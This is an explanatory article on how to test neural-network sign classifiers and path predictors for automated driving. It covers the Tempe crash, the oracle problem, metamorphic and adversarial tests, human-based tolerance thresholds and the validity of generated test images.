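# Testing visual classifiers and path predictors for driving with metamorphic, adversarial and reference-input tests

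## The two components and why their outputs are hard to check

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive a vehicle with at most human supervision. *Design Automation for Intelligent Automotive Systems*, by Lan, Huang and colleagues, divides such a system into three modules. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to work out what surrounds the vehicle. Decision predicts what will happen next and plans the vehicle's path, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Perception and decision rely heavily on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

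Most of the testing questions concern two components built from such networks. A visual classifier assigns a class such as "stop sign" or "cyclist" to an image or part of one. A path predictor forecasts a road user's future positions from its past positions, sometimes also using a map. Either component is easy to run on a test input, but its output is hard to check because nobody has written down the right output for most of the inputs a car will encounter.

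### What a visual classifier computes

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across it. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On a single-channel patch whose rows are all 10, 10, 200, each row contributes 190 and the sum is 570. On a patch of uniform brightness, the sum is 0. So this filter responds to edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right, wherever they are in the picture.

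One layer of the network holds many such filters, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it can detect combinations of patterns. Edges can be combined into corners this way, and corners into something like an octagon. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear step, often just setting negative sums to zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "stop sign", "speed limit" and "billboard" become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs "stop sign". The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 84% of such images are stop signs, even though the 0.84 looks like a probability.

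During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of weights until the network's outputs match the labels that people gave to a large collection of images. The program therefore contains no rule about octagons that a tester could read and check. Lan and colleagues write that the parameters of a trained network are visible, but it is not clear how they relate to the properties a safety engineer cares about.

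### What a path predictor computes

A path predictor takes a sequence of observations as input. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of Argoverse 2, a standard path-prediction benchmark of about 250,000 driving scenes from six US cities. Each scene lasts 11 seconds and gives the position, speed and heading of every road user ten times a second. The predictor gets the first 5 seconds, about 50 observations per road user, and has to forecast the remaining 6.

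A recurrent network processes the track one observation at a time. At each step it computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the latest observation. At the end of the track, the hidden state is the network's only record of the past, and another part of the network, the decoder, uses it to predict future positions.

How much of the past survives depends on gates. *Manifold Navigation Learning Using Recurrent Networks* (2026), which concerns navigation rather than road users, uses a common design called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. A velocity enters at each step. A reset gate controls how far the old state influences a candidate for the new one, and an update gate mixes the candidate with the old state. In one common notation the mixing rule, for each entry of the state, is

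new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate,

where z is the update gate's value between 0 and 1. If an entry stands at 0.8 and the candidate is 0.2, a gate of 0.25 gives 0.65 and most of the old value stays. A gate of 0.9 gives 0.26 and the past is nearly gone. The network computes z afresh at every step from its learned weights, so a sharp turn can overwrite what ten seconds of steady driving would only have nudged. It also means that two cars at the same spot can get different forecasts because they arrived there differently. A tester has to supply whole tracks.

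Transformers now predict paths more accurately than recurrent networks. Salehi and colleagues trace the field's history from Kalman filters, which extrapolate under simple assumptions such as constant velocity, through convolutional and recurrent networks (notably the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a relative of the GRU) to transformers. A transformer uses an operation called attention to draw directly on every past observation, along with nearby road users and lanes, whereas a recurrent network summarizes the past in a single running state. Attention helps on long sequences, where recurrent networks are hard to train. The model they study, DeMo++, was in the top ten of the Argoverse 2 leaderboard when they wrote. It predicts six possible paths for each road user, each with a confidence score.

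Some recent predictors still use recurrence, though. *STRAP* (2025) predicts vehicle paths with a combined transformer and LSTM. Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) note in *SHARP* that current models commonly encode past tracks with either attention or state-space models. State-space models also update an internal state step by step. The *SHARP* predictor is a streaming transformer that processes short windows of observation and carries an encoded summary of the scene from each window to the next. For testing, that summary raises much the same concern as a hidden state, because something from earlier in the drive can affect the present forecast. All of these are research models, and leaderboard rankings don't show which models production cars run.

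Path predictors of every design take an estimated track as input. The benchmark tracks are cleaner than those available to a car in traffic, because their makers removed detection and tracking noise afterwards. When Salehi and colleagues added noise to the positions, speeds and headings, DeMo++'s accuracy worsened by a factor of 1.3 at small noise levels and by up to 3.9 at the highest levels they considered realistic.

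### When the class changes: the Tempe crash

Perception can spoil a forecast by supplying noisy positions or a wrong class. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was running a developmental driving system installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what the system computed in the last seconds before the crash.

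The system gave most classified objects a goal. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. The system combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate possible paths. If the object's class changed, the system generated the new path without that history. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as standing still. The timeline below condenses the one that the NTSB drew up from the recorded data.

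| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
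| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the system changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no history, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, she had kept the same class long enough to build up some history, but the forecast was still wrong because the goal assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle" was to travel along the lane. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not give pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could have extrapolated a crossing from her observed velocity only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

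By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the system delayed its response for another second. The NTSB also found that the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road.

This case shows how path prediction can depend on classification. A forecast can fail because the object's class keeps changing, even when the measured positions would have shown a person steadily crossing a road. The case is an imperfect example of a convolutional classifier misleading a recurrent predictor. In the timeline, the classes come from radar and lidar, not the cameras, and NTSB describes the path prediction in terms of goals and tracking history.

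Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after its class changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report supporting the main one, the company reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly about 88 metres and 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the repaired rule works, because the new version contained other changes and classified her correctly so early that the rerun may hardly have tested what happens when the class keeps changing.

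### The oracle problem

In hindsight, the classifier in Tempe should clearly have output "pedestrian", and the path predictor should have output a path across the road. Someone testing the system beforehand would have needed such answers for situations that no one had yet examined.

In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a function from what the tester did and observed to true or false. The function can be partial, giving no verdict on some inputs. Barr and colleagues compare test oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. A test oracle is sound if the ground truth accepts everything the test oracle accepts, and complete if the test oracle accepts everything the ground truth accepts. An unsound oracle can pass a component that is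 wrong, which is a missed fault, and an incomplete one can fail a component that is right, which is a false alarm. Barr and colleagues point out that a test oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

The oracle problem, the difficulty of testing when the right output is unknown or impractical to establish, predates the use of neural networks in cars. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a large network of roads or cables. It is trivial to check that the path exists, but checking that no shorter one exists can be as hard as finding the path in the first place.

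For a visual classifier the right answer usually exists and there is only one. Anyone who looks at the photograph can supply it. The trouble is that somebody has to. A single camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, and at five seconds per label that hour costs 150 hours of human work. Writing a specification instead does not help, because nobody can define the set of all images that show a human being, a difficulty that Lan and colleagues single out as a reason why formal checking of such networks is so limited. (There are borderline images too. A woman pushing a bicycle could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist depending on the labelling rules, and the tester has to settle that before calling either output wrong.)

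For a path predictor, by contrast, the road user's actual path is easy to obtain by recording for six more seconds. But it is only one of the paths the road user might have taken. Suppose that of 100 pedestrians who stand at a kerb in much the same way, 70 wait and 30 cross. A predictor that gives waiting a 70% chance and crossing 30% has the probabilities exactly right, yet 30 of the 100 recordings will contradict its most probable path. More annotation does not solve this, because no annotator knows what a particular pedestrian would have done on another day. Whether a prediction matches the recording may therefore depend on luck rather than on the quality of the predictor.

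### Measuring a forecast against the recording

Researchers still compare forecasts with recordings because they have no better reference, and they mostly use two measures. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions over all forecast time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step.

For example, a car's positions at one-second intervals, in metres, are (−20, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 0). A predictor extrapolates a straight line through (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), but the car drifts left and its recorded positions are (10, 0), (20, 1) and (30, 3). The distances between the predicted and recorded positions are 0, 1 and 3 m. The average displacement error (ADE) is (0 + 1 + 3) / 3, or about 1.33 m, and the final displacement error (FDE) is 3 m.

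The ADE alone cannot distinguish a small constant offset from a growing one. A forecast that was 1.33 m off at every step would have the same ADE but an FDE of only 1.33 m. Both metrics ignore direction, so an endpoint 3 m to one side gives an FDE of 3 m whether it lies in the same wide lane or in the path of oncoming traffic. When a predictor offers several paths, as DeMo++ does with six, benchmarks usually score only the path closest to the recording, a practice known as best-of-K.

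### Three substitutes for a known answer

When testers have no correct output to compare against, they use three kinds of test instead. One photograph of a stop sign and the track of the car described above are enough to illustrate all three.

A reference-input test takes an input whose correct output is known, the reference input, and uses it to judge the output for a nearby input. If someone has labelled the photograph "stop sign", the next frame of the same video, a thirtieth of a second later, almost certainly shows a stop sign too, so the classifier should output that class. For the car, the reference is the recorded track together with its recorded continuation. The tester might shift the past positions 10 cm to one side and check whether the forecast is still close to (10, 0), (20, 1), (30, 3). The test's weakness is that "nearby" has no exact limit, and a few frames later the sign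 may have left the picture.

A metamorphic test compares two outputs with each other, so it doesn't need a known correct answer. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain the idea with a program that computes sines. Few people would know whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the program should return the same value for 12 and for π − 12, up to rounding. If the two values differ, at least one is wrong, even though the tester does not know which. In general, a metamorphic relation connects two or more inputs and their outputs. It specifies how to change an original input, called the source input, into a follow-up input, and how the two outputs should then compare. The outputs don't have to be equal. For example, a search engine should return at most as many results for two keywords as for one of them alone.

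A program can pass a metamorphic test and still be badly wrong. For example, a sine program that returned twice the correct value, or zero for every input, would always satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Testers therefore use several relations, each chosen to catch a likely fault. For their shortest-path program, Chen and colleagues swap the start and the destination, which must leave the distance unchanged if every link runs both ways. They also query parts of the returned path to check that the distances add up.

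For the stop sign, a tester could darken the photograph slightly and require the same class as before, without needing a label. For the car, the tester could rotate the whole scene by 90 degrees, so that the past track becomes (0, −20), (0, −10), (0, 0). The forecast should rotate with it, from (10, 0), (20, 0), (30, 0) to (0, 10), (0, 20), (0, 30). The test passes even though the original forecast was 3 m out at the end, because the error rotates too. Some designs always pass this test. Prutsch and colleagues, for example, express the scene relative to the latest position and heading of the road user being forecast, which removes the rotation before the network computes anything. A relation closer to the Tempe crash would keep every position as it is, change the class at a single time step, and require that the forecast still show movement. The tester would not need to know where the pedestrian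 was going. Unlike the sine identity, none of these driving relations is a theorem. If a tester darkens the photograph until the sign is invisible, a change of class does not show a fault in the classifier.

An adversarial test searches for a change to the input, within a stated limit called the perturbation bound, that makes the component wrong. The tester might allow every number in a stop-sign photograph to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for most people to notice, and search for a combination of changes that makes the classifier output something other than "stop sign". The test targets what Lan and colleagues call local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified input if the correct class keeps the top score for every input within a given distance of it. Testers can't try every input, because a 200×200 colour image holds 120,000 numbers, and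 17 possible values for each give 17 to the power of 120,000 combinations. Exact verification is possible for small networks, but Lan and colleagues explain that the problem is NP-complete for the common kind of network that sets negative sums to zero, and that exact methods can hardly handle large networks. Testers therefore search, usually by following the direction in which the correct class loses score fastest. Finding a failure proves that the network is not locally robust at that image, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

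With the car, the tester could let each past position move by up to 10 cm and search for the combination of moves that pushes the forecast furthest from the recorded path. Unlike a class, which either changes or stays the same, a predicted path nearly always shifts a little when its input does, so the tester has to decide beforehand how many metres of shift count as a failure.

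## Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

A tester should write down four things before running any test: the operating conditions in which the component has to work, the change that the test may make to the input, the effect this change should have on the output, and the limit on how far a forecast may shift. A tester who picks the limit afterwards can turn almost any result into a pass. For example, if the largest shift among a hundred forecasts is 1.4 m, a team with a deadline might accept a tolerance of 1.5 m, which all hundred forecasts would pass.

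*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, proposed a similar format for perception software. Each requirement specifies a change to the input, a range for the size of that change, and whether each output should stay fixed or move with the input. An object detector, which draws a box around each object and gives its class, has outputs of both kinds. If the objects in a picture move 20 pixels to the right, the boxes should too, but the classes, box sizes and number of detected objects should stay the same.

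A complete criterion also includes operating conditions and a tolerance. The examples below show what one might look like for each of the two components. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project would have to justify each one based on its own cameras and roads.

| | Sign classifier | Path predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Daylight, no rain or snow; one unobstructed stop sign, at least 40 pixels high in the front camera's image | Cars in a straight lane 3.5 m wide, driving at 8 to 12 m/s; 5 seconds of past positions, ten per second |
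| Permitted change | Multiply all pixel values by one factor between 0.5 and 1 | Move each past position by a random error of up to 10 cm |
| Expected effect | The class stays the same | The most probable path for the next 6 seconds stays the same |
| Tolerance | At most 2 changed classes in 1,000 images | The endpoint moves at most 0.8 m sideways and 2 m along the lane |

The sideways tolerance is based on the width of the lane. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so a larger shift would put the forecast over the line. Along the lane, 2 m is only a fifth of a second of driving at 10 m/s. DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer a car, instead bases its tolerance on the network's error on unaltered images, so a less accurate network gets a larger tolerance.

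The random errors in the table represent sensor noise. If the altered track is meant to represent the car's actual path, it must also stay within the limits of steering and acceleration.

The third row needs more care when a predictor offers several paths. Suppose a predictor gives 36% to staying in the lane and 34% to moving one lane over, and noise swaps the two figures. The endpoint of the most probable path jumps by 3.5 m and the test fails, although the forecast as a whole has hardly changed. The tester could instead compare each path with its nearest counterpart and set a separate limit for the change in confidence, but this too has to be decided beforehand.

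### Changes that alter the right answer

A tester who mirrors a photograph of a "turn left" sign gets a "turn right" sign. A classifier that now outputs "turn right" is correct, and a test that requires the original class raises a false alarm. For this pair of signs, the test should require the classes to swap. A mirrored stop sign keeps its octagon, but its letters run backwards and no road has such a sign, so the image is no longer a valid input. The blank yield triangle used in much of Europe looks the same when mirrored, so its class should stay the same.

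Whether a change of class in fog counts as a failure depends on how thick the fog is. A common model of fog computes each new pixel as t × original + (1 − t) × grey, where t is the share of light that gets through. If the letters on a sign have a brightness of 240 and the background 60, they differ by 180 in clear air. At t = 0.5 the difference is 90 and the sign is easy to read. At t = 0.02 it is 3.6, which can disappear in the camera's own noise. The sign is then practically invisible, so a change of class is not a failure of the classifier, though driving on at full speed in such fog would be a separate failure of the car.

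Whether a changed output counts as a failure also depends on the task. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, list several tools that add rain, fog or snow to road images and expect the network's output to stay the same. This is reasonable for a sign classifier as long as the sign remains readable, but doubtful for a network that outputs a steering angle, because a slippery road can call for different steering. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) excludes rain and snow from its tests of lane-keeping networks for that reason. It still keeps "winter" among its 52 permitted conditions, so deciding which conditions to exclude is not easy. Path predictors raise the same issue. Moving a pedestrian's track one metre sideways can take the person off the pavement and into the road,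 where the recorded continuation may no longer be a sensible answer.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, state formally what a permitted change has to satisfy. Let t(x, p) be the input x after a change with setting p, and let O(x) be the right answer for x. A rule about which settings to allow is sound if, for every x and every allowed p,

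O(t(x, p)) = O(x).

The words "for every x" make this requirement very demanding. A rule that allows any darkening factor from 0.5 to 1 fails it if even one photograph in the operating conditions is so dim that halving its brightness hides the sign. Dunn and colleagues' rule limits how far a test may alter the internal values of an image-generating network. According to the people they asked, about 80% of the resulting tests kept their original label, which Dunn and colleagues consider high enough to reveal faults. That may well be high enough if somebody checks each failure afterwards, but the other 20% would far exceed a tolerance of 2 changed classes in 1,000.

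### Setting the limit by what people can still recognise

Hu and colleagues suggest using human perception to decide how large a change to permit. Their first paper used a formula that estimates whether people can see a distortion. They added faint random noise (variance 0.001) to a street photograph and ran YOLOv4, an object detector, on both versions. In the noisy version, the detector misclassified a sign as a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original.

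For the same photograph, the formula classed noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do when programmers specify noise as a variance, that is a standard deviation of 0.26, or about 66 of the 255 brightness levels. Most people would surely notice that much noise, so a formula of this kind needs checking against real observers. The group's next paper centres on experiments with people.

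In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the principle that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the component's either. To choose the changes, they took 50 image transformations from two public software collections and kept the 45 that matched an entry in a checklist of hazards for computer vision. From the 31 of these that could vary continuously in strength, they picked eight that represent different hazards.

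They then needed a common scale. The setting of a transformation is a poor guide to its effect, because brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. Their measure of visual change, Δv, compares the two images directly:

Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image; otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of an original image's visual information remains in an altered version. It equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. A frosted photograph with a VIF of 0.16 has a visual change of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84.

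Hu and colleagues then ran the experiment with about 2,000 people, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of noise, and had to choose between "car" and "not car". The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each transformation, and five people saw each image. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues collected 80,000 answers for the main set of photographs, which came from the large public collection ImageNet.

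Finally, they sorted the pairs by visual change, grouped them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find two thresholds for each transformation. Above the first, people are significantly less accurate than on the original images. Above the second, their answers match the ones they gave for the originals less often than they do for barely altered images. The group repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of images only 32 pixels wide.

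| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
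| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

Most of these limits are generous. People could still tell cars from other things when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. But that is an easy task, and a driver who has to distinguish a 30 from an 80 on a speed-limit sign would presumably fail with much less blur. The limits also depend on the images. For JPEG compression, the limit is 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues found that random subsets of their ImageNet data gave much the same result, so a team can reuse a limit for new images of the same kind. The team would need a new experiment for its own cameras and signs.

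The thresholds lead to two requirements. The first, checked with a reference-input test, compares the component's accuracy on altered images within the permitted range with its accuracy on the originals. The second, checked with a metamorphic test, requires the component's answers to stay the same after alterations within that range as often as they do for the 5% of images with the least visual change.

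For example, ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, had an accuracy of 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% on images with Gaussian noise, a drop of 0.45 percentage points. The standard deviation of that drop, estimated by repeated sampling, was 0.61 points. Hu and colleagues count the requirement as met only if the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Here the sum is about 1.45 points, so ResNet50 fails.

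None of the 13 classifiers tested met either requirement at this level of confidence. This is less serious than it sounds, because with a standard deviation of 0.61, a classifier would have to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on the originals to pass, and one already at 99.53% can gain less than half a point. The sizes of the drops are more informative. The ImageNet classifiers lost about half a percentage point at most, while one CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 99.36% to 91.33% under changes of contrast.

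The method also ranked some classifiers differently from existing benchmarks, which apply each transformation at five preset strengths. One classifier came first of seven on a benchmark for JPEG compression but fifth by loss of accuracy within the human range. Another came second on both measures but last at keeping the answers it had given for the original images, which a tester looking only at accuracy would have missed.

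These thresholds describe the average observer over many images, so an individual image can lie within the range and still be unrecognisable. VIF suits changes such as blur, noise and brightness, but it can't handle a mirrored sign or a moved object, where the tester has to work out what the right answer has become.

The group has since extended the approach to object detection and to instance segmentation, in which the network also draws an outline around each object. These tasks share steps, such as finding and classifying an object. Reusing the human results for the shared steps can cut the experiment time by a third.

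### How often generated tests are invalid

Many test generators synthesise new images rather than only changing blur or brightness. They usually start from an image with a known class, alter it until the classifier outputs a different class, and assume that the original class still applies. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption for five generators. They call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it any class from the task, even if that is no longer its original class.

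The generators DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative networks, and DeepJanus edits the outlines of digits. Each generator produced 100 images from handwritten fives and 100 from fives on house-number plates. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet photographs of pizza. The 220 raters, again from Mechanical Turk, chose the class they saw or marked the image as outside the task. Two people rated each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped images on which the two raters disagreed.

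For handwriting, 96% of the images were valid on average. For house numbers, about 81% were valid, and on average only 38% of those still showed a five. Sinvad produced 90% valid house numbers, but only 9% of those kept their class, so most of its images were valid pictures of some other digit. If a five has become a one and the classifier outputs "1", the reported failure is a false alarm.

Such cases are more likely because these generators keep an image only when the classifier's output differs from the original class, and actually turning the five into another digit is an easy way to change the output. The published rates probably also overstate how well the generators perform, because they exclude images on which raters disagreed, which are presumably the most doubtful. Raters agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house-number images.

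Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produce sharper pictures than older generative networks. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared them with two older designs, using 364 human raters. Results for the diffusion model varied enormously with the subject. At the larger of two starting step sizes, it produced 73 misclassified pizzas, all valid, of which 63 were still pizzas to the raters. Of 87 misclassified teddy bears, 82 were valid and 46 were still teddy bears. But of 95 misclassified house numbers, 22 were valid and only 4 had kept their digit. (Images on which raters disagreed stay in these totals, so the rates are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's.)

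*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generator, which attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model. It adjusts that network separately for each test until the classifier fails, while penalising differences from the starting image. Raters found the original class in 79% of the results, against 46% and 29% for two earlier tools. The study was small, with 20 usable responses, each covering one image per class and tool, and one of the earlier tools supported only two of the ten classes. Agreement between raters was only fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rated images showed classes such as sharks, hens and pizzas. The generator also made street scenes on which an object detector failed every time, but nobody rated those.

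In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of rare driving situations, five raters judged 250 synthetic images made from 29 scenes. On both realism and physical plausibility, 91% of the images received a median score of at least 4 out of 5, and the raters agreed fairly well. Real photographs scored somewhat higher. These scores are good, but they cover only images that had already been accepted into the benchmark. A realistic image also may not preserve the correct answer, as with the convincing house numbers that had the wrong digit.

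### Screening the inputs

With rates like these, a tester has to filter the inputs, and looking at every image takes a lot of time. One automatic approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. It often uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Autoencoders are less accurate at rebuilding images that differ from their training data, so a large error suggests a strange input.

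Riccio and Tonella compared two such validators with their human raters. DAIV sets its cut-off where it best separates ordinary images from a collection chosen from outside the task, such as pictures of clothing when the task is to read digits. SelfOracle sets its cut-off by the share of ordinary images the tester is willing to reject, here 0.01%. Overall, the two agreed with people on 78% of the images, but their errors varied greatly between generators. The last row of the table shows a different kind of validator, from *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*.

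| Validator | Images | Valid images it rejected | Invalid images it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | Handwriting, DeepXplore | 65 of 75 | 18 of 18 |
| SelfOracle | Handwriting, DeepXplore | 60 of 75 | 18 of 18 |
| DAIV | House numbers, DeepXplore | 31 of 52 | 6 of 16 |
| SelfOracle | House numbers, DeepXplore | 1 of 52 | 16 of 16 |
| DAIV | House numbers, DeepJanus | 46 of 46 | 0 of 30 |
| SelfOracle | House numbers, DeepJanus | 46 of 46 | 1 of 30 |
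| DAIV or SelfOracle | Photographs, four generators | 0 of 64 | 6 of 6 |
| Road-shape comparison | Altered road images | 16 of 64 | 3 of 23 |

On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, both validators did nearly the opposite of what a tester wants. They rejected images for a trace of grey in the background, which is perfectly black in the originals, even though people could read the digits easily. They also passed all 18 images that people could not recognise. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost completely white or black, and a nearly blank image is presumably easy to rebuild. On ImageNet, the validators had trouble because an autoencoder trained on so many kinds of photograph can rebuild almost anything, including patchworks of texture that mean nothing to a person. Neither validator checks the class, and both passed all of Sinvad's house numbers.

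A further objection for driving is that an input far from the training data may be either invalid or a rare situation that the developers forgot, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Such situations are among the most valuable tests. Attaoui and Pastore steer their search towards likely failures using a related measure, surprise adequacy, which compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. One tool can therefore discard an image because it differs from the training data, while another is designed to find such images.

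The road-shape comparison checks something closer to the right answer, because the shape of the road matters most for lane keeping. The validator uses a second network to mark the road pixels in the original and altered images, and it rejects the alteration if the overlap score is below 0.9. Thirty-five people judged 108 such pairs and reached a two-thirds majority on 87. The paper reports that the validator wrongly passed 3% of all 87 pairs and wrongly rejected 18%. The error rates are higher within each group. The validator passed 3 (13%) of the 23 alterations that people judged to have changed the road, and it rejected a quarter of the 64 that they judged to have left it unchanged.

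A higher failure count can simply mean that the generator made worse test images. This validator rejected about 48% of the images made by giving a diffusion model a written editing instruction, but less than 1% when the model could repaint only the road's surroundings. In unfamiliar conditions, one lane-keeping network failed in 82.5% of the track's sectors with the first kind of image and in 12.5% with the second. People found the first kind less realistic, and the paper suggests that this may be part of why the networks failed.

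A validator should not depend on the component under test. Weissl and colleagues accepted a generated street scene as a starting point if the detector they were testing found the requested object among its top detections. A detector that reports cars where there are none would let in scenes without cars.

Researchers still judge the other methods against human review, but human reviewers also make errors. Two people often disagree about a small, blurred house number, and a strict reviewer may reject images that a real camera would produce. Asking "Is there a pizza in this picture?" also gives away the expected answer, a problem that offering a list of classes avoids. *DiffGAN* (2024) has three experts vote on each image in a sample without knowing which tool made it, then resamples their verdicts 1,000 times to estimate what share of all the images are valid. If 160 of 200 sampled images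 were valid, the share would probably lie between about 74% and 86%. That range accounts for sampling error but not for errors that all three experts share.

Reviewers need to watch a replay of a track to judge it. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) describes a survey in which 30 experienced drivers watched 12 videos of simulated traffic and rated how realistic the paths of the surrounding vehicles looked. Drivers can probably spot a car that slides sideways, but they are unlikely to notice a 10 cm error in a past position. Even a perfectly realistic track doesn't establish where the car should go next.

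## Comparing outputs with labelled and recorded reference inputs

A tester with a few thousand labelled photographs can judge many more images than those, as long as each new image closely resembles one of them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a formal rule. They start from a finite set X of correctly labelled inputs. A new input x′ passes if X contains at least one input x for which

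‖x − x′‖ ≤ b and f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the class the network outputs for x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and b is the largest distance at which the tester expects the same class.

Sun, Wu and colleagues use a slightly different version in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their tool alternates between running the network and solving equations to find a new input that would activate chosen parts of the network. They call a generated input valid if at least one reference lies within distance b of it. A valid input passes if it gets the same class as the nearest reference.

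The two versions differ on inputs that are far from every reference. Taken literally, the rule in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* fails such an input, because no x satisfies the condition. The concolic version discards it as invalid, which seems better, since the tester doesn't know the right answer. Their results can also differ when an input is close to references of two classes. Suppose an image is 0.1 away from a photograph of a 30 sign and 0.2 from one of an 80 sign, and b is 0.25. If the network classifies both photographs correctly, the concolic version requires "30", while the other version accepts either answer.

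### Choosing the references, the distance and the bound

The training images are an obvious reference set, and the concolic paper suggests them. The network classifies nearly all of them correctly, so tests rarely start from a misclassified image. But the network was fitted to those images and may well be more stable around them than elsewhere, so labelled images kept out of training make a fairer test. These images also need to cover the conditions the classifier will operate in, because daylight photographs are no use for judging it at dusk.

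The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. The table shows three changes to a 200 × 200 pixel colour photograph, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Change | Largest change to any value (L∞) | Straight-line distance (L2) | Number of changed pixels (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 8/255 | 0.03 | 10.9 | 40,000 |
| A black patch of 20×20 pixels turns white | 1 | 34.6 | 400 |
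| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |

A limit of 0.04 on the largest change allows the slight brightening but rules out a single dead pixel, while a limit of 400 changed pixels does the opposite. All three distances work poorly for movement. If the camera shifts by one pixel, every sharp edge in the picture moves, and the distances can be large even though a person would see the same photograph. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which distance is best and that the best choice probably depends on the problem.

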